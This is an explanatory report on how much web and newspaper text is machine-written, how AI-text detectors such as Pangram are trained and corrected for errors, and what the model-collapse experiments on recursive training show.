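If the inference is right, blocking whole domains removes too much. Dropping Space Daily would also remove articles published decades before language models could write them, while keeping it would admit whatever the new owner published. A developer could keep only the older articles, but would need to know when the site changed hands, which Common Crawl's ranking doesn't show.

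## Machine-written articles in 1,500 American newspapers

A developer who recognises a content farm can leave its whole domain out of a corpus and lose little. Leaving out a newspaper that publishes some model-written articles would also lose its own reporting. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. An AI-text detector flagged 9.1% of them, about 17,000, as wholly or partly model-written.

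Russell and colleagues started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the quarter that were reachable and had a working RSS feed, a file that lists a site's newest articles. About twice a week from mid-June to mid-September, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. They ran every article through Pangram, the detector that NewsGuard also uses, which labelled about 5% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed. They also counted Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" verdicts as mixed, so some of those articles may be doubtful cases rather than joint work by a reporter and a model.

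### Where the flagged articles are

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

The high rate at smaller newspapers comes from a minority of them. On average, these papers had 8.5% of their articles flagged, but the median paper had only 2.9%. Papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst's papers were below 1%. At Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports. Weather makes up less than 1% of the collection, though, so it accounts for only about 2% of all flagged articles.

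At three national newspapers combined, the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces that summer and 0.71% of news articles, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio was 10 at the *Post* and 1.6 at the *Times*. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and most of their authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists.

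### How a detector learns

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained Pangram, a neural network. They gathered about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any could be a chatbot's work. For a sample of these, they had language models write counterparts, called mirrors, on the same topic and at about the same length. The mirror of a 450-word report about a council closing a bridge would be another 450-word report about the closure. Because topic and length don't distinguish the two, the network has to learn differences in style and wording.

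Emi and Spero then ran the trained network on the larger pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They made mirrors of these, added both versions to the training data and trained the network again. Repeating this process reduced the share of human-written news articles that Pangram flagged from 0.55% to 0.001%. The pool held 500,000 news articles, so at that rate even a test on all of them would have produced only five errors.

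A detector makes a false positive error when it flags human-written text and a false negative error when it misses model-written text. Both error rates depend on the kind of text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained several detectors on paired answers from people and chatbots. The best were almost perfect on text like their training data, but all of them did worse on a different collection. Pangram may have a similar problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an open Pangram model had a false positive rate of 4.5% on English web pages at a threshold meant to give 1%, though that figure includes any control pages that were in fact machine-written.

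### How many flags are wrong

Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles, of which a language model wrote 90 and people wrote 910. Emi and Spero report that Pangram caught more than 97% of the texts from every model they tested. If it misses 3%, it flags about 87 of the 90. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it also wrongly flags 910 × 0.00001 = 0.009 human-written articles, or about one in every 110,000 articles published. Higher error rates give very different results:

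| Detector and test | False positives | False negatives | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, news | 0.001% | 3% | 87 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Pangram, older opinion articles | 0.10% | 3% (assumed) | 87 | 0.9 | 1% |
| GPTZero, 2024 benchmark | 2% | 10% | 81 | 18 | 18% |

The second row uses a check by Russell and colleagues, in which Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. The third row uses Emi and Spero's 2024 measurement of a competing detector, GPTZero, and later versions may be better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero made an error on 200 human-written texts and 200 from recent models. However, a detector with a false positive rate of about 1.5% could still get all 200 human texts right, and that rate would mean 14 wrong flags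 in the example.

Wrong flags also make up a larger share of all flags when model-written articles are rarer. Pangram flagged only 0.71% of news articles in the three national papers, so with a false positive rate of 0.10%, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong.

### Light editing, formulaic prose and a single vendor

A flag doesn't show how much of the work a model did. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. It flagged none of the originals, but 64% after a language model had polished them. The model was told to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which goes further than correcting grammar. Still, if a reporter attends a council meeting, writes the story and asks a chatbot to smooth it, that story could easily end up among the 9%.

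Russell and colleagues accept that they cannot tell what a model contributed to a mixed article, and they draw no conclusions about individual journalists. They also found signs of real reporting in many flagged articles: of those with a quotation longer than 50 words, 76% had at least one such quotation that Pangram judged human-written. How much this objection matters depends on the harm in question. The facts in a polished article may be as sound as the reporter's notes, but the article still adds a model's phrasing to the corpus and so may reduce variety.

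Pangram might also mistake formulaic human writing, such as weather and sports reports, for a model's. Russell and colleagues reply that its flags on opinion articles did not differ significantly between topics in 2022 but differed sharply in 2025. They also traced ten reporters who had several flagged articles each. Pangram flagged almost nothing these reporters wrote before ChatGPT but 40% of what they published in 2025, so their personal styles are unlikely to be the cause.

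These checks are weak evidence about weather reports. Pangram flagged only five opinion articles from 2022, too few to show a pattern across topics, and hardly any of the articles in either check were about weather. Running Pangram on weather reports that the same newspapers published in 2019 would be a better test. If every flag on a weather report were wrong, the overall 9% would barely change, but the ranking of topics would be different.

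The audit also depends heavily on one company's product. Pangram is closed-source, as *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) notes, and Emi and Spero are among the audit's authors. To check Pangram's labels, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 98% of the first group but only 78% of the second. Russell and colleagues suggest that the two detectors treat mixed text differently. That doesn't fully explain the gap. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled the remaining 108 articles in the second group entirely human.

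The overall rate seems more reliable than the individual labels. If GPTZero had followed the same pattern across the whole collection, it would have flagged between 6% and 10% of the articles, depending on how many of Pangram's mixed articles it classified as human-written.

### Invented claims

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They looked for hallucinations, which they define as fluent, coherent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source. They found hallucinations in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones, a ratio of 8.2. The samples are small, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 20.

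This definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as inventions. The *LA Sentinel* reported that 52% of adult US women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, when the figure was 19%. *Suncoast News* quoted remarks from a commissioners' meeting that are not in the transcript. *The Advocate-Messenger*, in an article about its own history, said it printed five days a week, but it prints only twice.

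The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the newspaper. Flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. The paper also doesn't mention whether the people checking the facts knew each article's label.

If the two rates held across the whole collection, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles and about 8,500 of the human-written ones would contain a false claim. AI-generated articles would make up about a third of those with a false claim in these two groups, although they are only a twentieth of the collection.

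### What readers are told

To see how often newspapers disclose their use of AI, Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven of the articles disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one banning it, and the other 186 had none. None of the ten reporters they traced disclosed using AI, including one who had 519 of 576 articles flagged in 2025.

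Readers seem to want disclosure, but it may hurt the newspapers that provide it. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) reports that 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate disclosure, but it also warns that disclosure can backfire. A corpus filter that searches for disclosure statements would find only about one in thirty flagged articles.

### Trusted domains

Like the established sites that Brown Brothers Media bought, newspapers have old links and good reputations, so their articles get into training corpora more easily than those of most content farms. Blocking every newspaper in the audit would remove about ten human-written articles for each flagged one, along with the only coverage of many local events. Errors in such coverage, like those in AP's stories about small companies, may never be contradicted.

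Russell and colleagues also looked for stories that appeared more than once in their collection. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the almost identical copies as AI-generated, but 14.3% of those that were only similar. Some newspapers are probably using models to rewrite stories from elsewhere, and near-duplicate removal could miss the rewritten versions.

A newspaper's domain can also keep its reputation after its reporters have left. For *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, an article for the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) spent months following several local news sites. One was centraljersey.com, which has carried several local papers, including the *Princeton Packet*, founded in 1786. At least three journalists had author pages there that listed stories they did not write and showed photographs of other people. Steven Bassin,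 a sports reporter who left almost four years ago, found his name on an October 2026 story about the footballer Lionel Messi.

False bylines make a human author less plausible, though they don't prove that a model wrote the stories. Another former reporter, Andrew Martins, last wrote for the papers in 2018 but had a byline on a stock-market story from July 2026. Martins's award-winning articles were no longer on the site. A crawler visiting now could collect the stock-market story under Martins's name, but the articles Martins wrote would be found only in older crawls.

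## How much of Common Crawl is machine-written

Newspapers supply only a small part of Common Crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was about 2% in December 2021. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

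These figures cover pages of every kind, from news reports to restaurant menus, and Visokay and colleagues give no separate figure for news.

### Sampling by links

A simple random sample of a crawl would contain few pages from the best-connected sites, so Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain higher if many high-scoring domains link to it. They divided the domains into six tiers, took every domain in the top tier (about 900 in each crawl) and a random selection from the other tiers, then drew random pages from each chosen domain. Afterwards they weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

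They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages. That removed 42% of the pages in the archive.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share written or edited by a model |
|---|---|
| On the most central 0.001% of domains | 11.6% |
| On the least central 90% of domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
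| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Shorter than 150 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or longer | 30.2% |

The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*. National news outlets and universities are mostly in the middle tiers. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages, and include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant. These two tiers account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Nearly all of their contribution came from model-written text becoming more common on such sites, rather than from the crawl including more of them.

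The differences mostly remain when Visokay and colleagues compare pages that are alike in other respects. For example, the gap between .com and .gov narrows from 23.6 points to 18.9 if both have the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality. The figure for pages without English is the least certain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of the analysis that fit the data reasonably well.

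### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The share of pages that an AI-text detector flags is not the share that models wrote. Two error rates connect them. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of machine-written pages is p, the detector flags

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

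The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false positives. Solving for p gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

To measure specificity, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written hardly any of the web, and assumed that every page flagged as machine-written was a mistake. For their main detector, the open version of Pangram, this gives the 4.5% false positive rate on English-only pages mentioned earlier, or a specificity of 95.5%. As a check, they ran a newer commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. The open version's mistakes also clustered on particular sites, so page layouts may have caused many of them.

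The method treats every early flag as a mistake, so an automated earnings report from 2019 that the detector flags still counts as human writing. The 24% estimate is meant to cover only text from language models and leaves out the output of older template systems.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be machine-written, so Visokay and colleagues used test collections. The detector's sensitivity was 72.5% on entirely machine-written English text from collections not used to train it.

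Suppose the detector flags 300 out of 1,000 English-only pages. The correction gives

(0.300 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.680 = 0.375,

or 375 machine-written pages. The detector would catch 272 of those and wrongly flag 28 of the 625 human-written pages, which adds up to 300. Here the true share is higher than the flagged share, because the detector misses more machine-written pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

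The same detector flagged 28.5% of the old pages that mix English with another language. If it flagged 300 out of 1,000 new mixed-language pages and had the same sensitivity, the corrected estimate would be 34 machine-written pages, because almost all the flags would be false. About a quarter of the pages in the crawl mix English with another language, so an analysis that applied the English-only error rate to every page would be badly wrong.

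In other languages, the problem is that the detector misses machine-written text. It caught only 36.3% of it in the non-English test collection, so even with no false positives, there would be nearly three machine-written pages for every one flagged. The collection also contains text from 2023-era models and lacks many of the crawl's languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese.

### What the Bayesian model adds

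The formula requires one fixed value for each error rate and gives no margin of error, but both rates vary in practice. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 2.2% of old English pages on .edu domains and 5.2% of those on .com domains. It detected between 66% and 100% of texts with any AI involvement, depending on the test collection.

Visokay and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model to estimate the error rates and the true share together. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to the values that fit the data. In this model, specificity can differ by language, page length, centrality and type of domain, while sensitivity can differ only by language. The model produces 8,000 sets of plausible values, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of them.

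The model also uses a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text. Binoculars scores a text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models, while Pangram learned from labelled examples, so the two should make different mistakes. They did on human-written pages. But Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls, so it added little information about machine-written pages, and the estimate depends mostly on Pangram.

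The most important assumption is that the detectors' error rates could shift once, after 2021, but otherwise stayed constant. Visokay and colleagues tried 14 other versions of the model that kept this shift and let the share of machine-written pages change over time. These and the main version put the share at between 22.3% and 24.2% in August 2026. A version without the shift gave 27.7% but fit the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let specificity keep changing from crawl to crawl, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

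Adding more pages to the pilot would not show why a detector flags more pages each year. Models may be writing more of the web, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human writing, perhaps because people who read a lot of chatbot prose have started to write like it. The old crawls can't show which explanation is right because they contain no human writing from 2026. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% covers only the uncertainty that remains if the error rates shifted just once, and the real uncertainty is a good deal wider.

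The estimate could also be too low. The published diagnostics imply that the fitted model puts Pangram's sensitivity above 90% on English pages. If the true figure is closer to the 72.5% from the test collections, the same number of flagged pages would mean more machine-written pages than the model estimates.

### Old pages and new ones

Two other measurements published in 2026 look very different. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and ran them through the same open Pangram model, which flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial version of Pangram on English pages from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of websites. It found that by mid-2025 a model had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites.

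| Source | Pages counted | Date | Corrected for detector errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | Yes | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | No | 35% |

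Much of the difference comes from whether a sample covers all pages on the web or only new ones. Suppose a county newspaper's website has 900 articles from before ChatGPT and 100 newer ones, and a model wrote 35 of the newer ones. Then 35% of the newer articles are machine-written, but only 3.5% of all articles on the site are. A crawl is like a sample of the whole site because it collects old pages along with new ones.

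In Pew Research Center's data, the detector flagged 35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. If they were typical, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older pages, an overall rate of 10% would mean that only about 26% of the pages in the crawl were newer than ChatGPT. That seems low after more than three and a half years, so dated pages, many of which are articles and blog posts, probably contain more machine-written text than undated ones.

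The two figures of 35% also match partly by luck. Pew's figure covers everything published over more than three years, including 2023, when models wrote much less of the web. Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in the first half of 2025.

### The gap between 10% and 24%

The age of the pages cannot explain why Pew's estimate is so much lower than Visokay and colleagues', because both sampled pages of every age, only a month apart. Pew studied English pages, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 33%, which makes the gap even wider.

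Page length explains part of the difference. Pew's sample includes pages with hardly any text, such as login forms, which lower the machine-written share. If 58% of English-only pages have enough text, as in the archive as a whole, and none of the rest is machine-written, then 33% of the longer pages is about 19% of all English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues calculated that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted pages as Pew did. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

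Pew also seems to have used a stricter detector setting than Visokay and colleagues did. A stricter setting produces fewer false positives but misses more machine-written text. Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at that setting the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of their old English-only pages. Correcting Pew's 10% for a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5% raises it to 12.6%, which would not close the gap by itself.

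All these estimates depend on detectors made by Pangram, which gave two of the three studies free use of its commercial detector. Pew's counts of particular words and punctuation marks provide a rough check without a detector. In pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026, and a set of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. People use these words too, so the counts can't show what share of pages is machine-written, but they make it unlikely that a detector fault alone explains the rise in flagged pages.

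### Newspapers compared with the rest of the web

The audit of American newspapers flagged 9.1% of new articles, about a quarter of the rate that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites at nearly the same time. But the samples differ. Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each site and tested only its longest paragraph, so a newspaper with thousands of articles counted the same as a site with only a few pages. Still, the large gap suggests that established newspapers were using models much less than other publishers.

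The search-marketing company Graphite tested 65,000 pages from Common Crawl with a detector called Surfer, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). It found that, among articles in general, machine-written ones briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and the two had been roughly equal since. Visokay and colleagues cite a later Graphite study in which the machine-written share of new articles stayed about level until early 2026.

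A steady machine-written share of new articles is hard to reconcile with faster growth in the machine-written share of the whole crawl. If a fraction r of the crawl's pages is replaced each year, and a share s of the new pages is machine-written, then the overall share p grows by about r(s − p) a year, so growth should slow as p approaches s. If a third of the pages were replaced each year and models wrote half of the new ones, p would grow by 13 percentage points a year when it was 11%, but by less than 9 points when it reached 24%.

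Visokay and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that models are now writing more of the pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions and small firms' websites, which would fit the rapid growth on the least central domains. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with chatbots. Part of the acceleration may instead come from the detector producing more false positives than it used to.

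### Variety, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what machine-written text is doing to the web. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they calculated how much of the new text was machine-written and measured something that should change with it if the belief were true. Then they checked whether the two rose and fell together. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They considered a result unlikely to be chance if its p-value was below 0.05.

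| Belief: as machine-written text increases, ... | Correlation | p-value | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| pages become more alike in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 | Yes |
| writing becomes more cheerful | 0.56 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| factual errors become more common | −0.19 | 0.27 | No |
| pages link less to other sites | −0.12 | 0.48 | No |
| text becomes longer and emptier | −0.02 | 0.89 | No |
| writing styles become more uniform | 0.24 | 0.17 | No |

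To compare meaning, the researchers used software that turns each page into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for pages on similar subjects. On a scale where identical pages score 1, machine-written pages had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both averages are low, so two random machine-written pages still had very little in common. The comparison also didn't control for subject matter. If people mostly use models to write marketing pages, those pages would resemble one another even if people had written them.

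The result on tone is stronger, with machine-written pages having an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest. The monthly correlations are weaker evidence than these direct comparisons, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the growth of machine-written text.

The test of factual accuracy was too small to be reassuring. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence on them. Each person handled five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over the whole period, or about eight a month. With so few pages, the monthly error rate varies widely by chance, which could easily hide a real increase.

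Only claims that the checkers could refute counted as errors. If a model invents a remark at a council meeting in a rural county, a checker will probably find nothing about it and choose "not enough evidence". The result is therefore compatible with the newspaper audit, which found far more false statements in machine-written articles than in human-written ones.

The test for a uniform style was also crude. It measured how many three-character sequences two pages shared, which depends heavily on their vocabulary and is a poor measure of tone or sentence structure. Of the Americans surveyed for the study, 83% agreed that individual styles were disappearing, and the test is weak evidence against that view.

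### From the crawl to a training corpus

These percentages don't measure the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, because developers filter the crawl first. Different filters can keep very different amounts of the same text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the filters behind the DCLM, FineWeb and C4 corpora kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that generates text to spoil AI training. That text is deliberately bad, so the filters could keep a larger or smaller share of ordinary machine-written articles.

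Developers also combine crawls from many years. By a rough average of Visokay and colleagues' estimates, a corpus drawn equally from all 71 crawls in their sample would be about 7% machine-written before filtering, because half of the crawls date from before models wrote much of the web. For a corpus built only from recent crawls, the share before filtering would be more than three times as high. Removing near-duplicates across crawls would raise the 7% figure, because old pages that appear in many crawls would then count only once.

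Models learn from tokens, not pages, and long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text. That alone would make the machine-written share of tokens higher than the share of pages. But a page counts as machine-written here even if a model only edited it, and a person may have written some of its sentences without a model's help. To find the true figure for a corpus, a developer would have to run a detector on the finished text and measure the detector's error rates on old pages that passed the same filters.

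## The experiment that produced model collapse

By August 2026, language models had written or edited roughly a quarter of the pages in a new Common Crawl archive. The fear that such text will make later models worse comes mostly from one experiment. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on text that an earlier version of it had written, then repeated this step nine times. The models' predictions got worse and their text became stranger. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

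The researchers first called the effect "model dementia" but changed the name to "model collapse" after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog that co-author Ross Anderson wrote for. The preprint's title came from Google's chatbot Bard.

### Nine rounds of retraining

The model was OPT-125m, which Meta had released in 2022. It has 125 million weights, so it was tiny even by the standards of 2023. The text was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. OPT-125m had already gone through pretraining, so the experiment tested fine-tuning, not the building of a model from nothing. It went like this:

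1. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m on the real articles. This was generation 0.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave generation 0 each block and had it write the next 64 tokens.
3. They collected these continuations into an artificial dataset as large as the original and fine-tuned generation 1 on it.
4. Generation 1 then wrote the dataset for generation 2, and so on up to generation 9.

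A perfect model would have reproduced the Wikipedia articles, because the true continuation of each block was the next block. Any change in the dataset therefore came from the model's errors.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment five times each. In one, the later generations saw no original text, and each trained for five epochs, or passes through its dataset. In the other, the researchers added a random 10% of the original text in every generation and trained for ten epochs. Because the number of epochs also differed, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

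The models generated text by beam search, which tracked the five most probable continuations at each step and kept the most probable one at the end. This leaves very little room for less likely wording, whereas chatbots usually allow for it by choosing tokens partly at random. Some of the variety was therefore probably lost when the text was generated, before any model was trained on it.

### Perplexity

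The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

Perplexity is the quantity that training lowers, averaged over the tokens and converted back from a logarithm, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1 / 0.1 = 10. On average, the model did as well as a random guess among ten equally likely tokens.

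Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on. Fine-tuning lowered this to 34. For the version without original text, Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This almost certainly means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, rather than from 20 to 28, because the starting value was 34 and the scale of their graph runs from 35 to 60. With 10% of the original text, the loss was minor, and the scale of the graph for that version ends at 42.

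Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, read the values off the published graphs and found that perplexity rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. Even at a perplexity of 62, the model predicted Wikipedia far better than it had before fine-tuning. Nine rounds of machine-written text had erased only part of what it had learned from the real articles.

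The researchers also used generation 0 to score the text that later generations wrote. More and more of it was highly predictable to generation 0, so the output was becoming more ordinary. But a small and growing share was text that generation 0 would almost never have written. It contained new mistakes that later generations had learned from earlier ones.

### From churches to jackrabbits

The best-known result is a single example. The prompt is a passage about who designed English parish church towers before 1360, and it cites a writer called Poyntz Wright. Every generation continued the same passage. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) gives six of the continuations:

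| Generation | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|
| 0 | Revival churches, including an "18th-century" one that dates from the late 19th century |
| 1 | St. Peter's Basilica, in Rome or in Buenos Aires, and Pope Innocent III |
| 3 | St. Peter's Basilica as part of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, twice in one sentence |
| 5 | A list of 24 languages |
| 7 | An interview in which "Wright" tells *The New York Times* about doing what he wants |
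| 9 | Black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits |

Black-tailed and white-tailed jackrabbits exist. The others seem to come from the model continuing a pattern after it had run out of facts.

The example is weak evidence about modern models. Generation 0 had trained only on human writing and still contradicted itself within a sentence, so the model wrote poorly from the start. The researchers also chose the passage, and one passage can't show how often the output drifted this far.

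Much of the later text was repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was causing the decline by penalising the models for repeated text. The penalty made the models produce less suitable words, and the next generations did even worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error, which can build up from one generation to the next.

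The most important source of error is that every sample is finite. If a model writes 10,000 news reports, some rare subjects will be missing by chance, and the next model can't learn them from those reports. This error would disappear with an infinite sample.

A model may also be too limited to represent its data, and training it on more data would not fix this. If council reports are either very short or very long, and the model can represent only a single typical length, it will produce many medium-length reports that no council reporter would write.

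Finally, because training is imperfect, even a large enough model with unlimited data may settle on the patterns that are easiest to learn with its training method. The *Nature* version added this error, which the 2023 preprint didn't list separately.

The researchers also distinguish early from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, the rare cases at its edges. Average scores may hardly change, because rare cases contribute little to an average. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they could detect only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. They showed full collapse in simpler models and through mathematical analysis.

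Later researchers have not agreed on what counts as collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which follows the OPT-125m design, notes that the field has no general definition. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues complain of inconsistent measures in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that one common definition requires a catastrophic decline that leaves the model useless. Under that definition, a rise in perplexity from 34 to about 60 would not count as collapse.

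### Why a bell curve shrinks

The simplest mathematical version replaces the language model with a bell curve. Suppose the lengths of council reports follow a bell curve with an average of 450 words and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 100 words. The model consists of just two numbers, the average and the standard deviation. Take 100 reports and calculate both numbers from their lengths. Draw 100 new lengths from the curve with those values, calculate both numbers again, and repeat the process.

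Each sample of M lengths gives a slightly different variance, which is the standard deviation squared. In symbols,

σ²ₙ₊₁ = σ²ₙ × F,

where F is a random factor that averages exactly 1. No single step is biased towards a smaller spread, so it's not obvious why the spread should shrink at all.

It shrinks because the factors multiply. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is less than 1. Over many generations, such losses accumulate. More exactly, F has a variance of 2 / (M − 1), which makes the average of its logarithm about −1 / (M − 1). After n generations, the variance is therefore typically about

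σ²ₙ ≈ σ²₀ × e^(−n / (M − 1)).

With 100 reports per generation, the standard deviation falls from 100 words to about 60 after 100 generations and to less than one word after 1,000. By then all the reports are practically the same length, which may not be 450 words because the average has also drifted. Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size, the spread goes to zero with probability 1.

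The proof doesn't establish how soon collapse happens. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. By the approximation above, halving the standard deviation takes about 140 generations with 100 samples per generation, and about 1.4 million with a million samples. Nobody will ever train that many generations of a language model. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no estimation method can fundamentally slow the decline without outside help, but the decline is already extremely slow with large samples.

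The bell curve example shows that copying from copies loses information even when every step is unbiased, but it can't explain why the language model's perplexity jumped within one generation. Beam search and imperfect training are more likely causes.

### A kind of report that disappears

Rare subjects can disappear much faster than the overall spread shrinks. Suppose that one in every 1,000 documents is a report on the election of a local drainage board. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 documents contains none is

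(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A model could simply count how often each kind of document appears and write new ones in the same proportions. If its sample contains no reports of drainage-board elections, it gives them a probability of zero and never writes one. The next model learns only from the first model's output, so the subject cannot return. Even if one sample contains one or two reports, the next may contain none. If the sample size stays fixed, this continues until only one kind of document is left, and there is a 99.9% chance that it won't be reports of drainage-board elections.

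Suresh and colleagues give a formula for how quickly this happens. Applied to the example, it gives these chances that the subject has vanished:

| Documents in each generation | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

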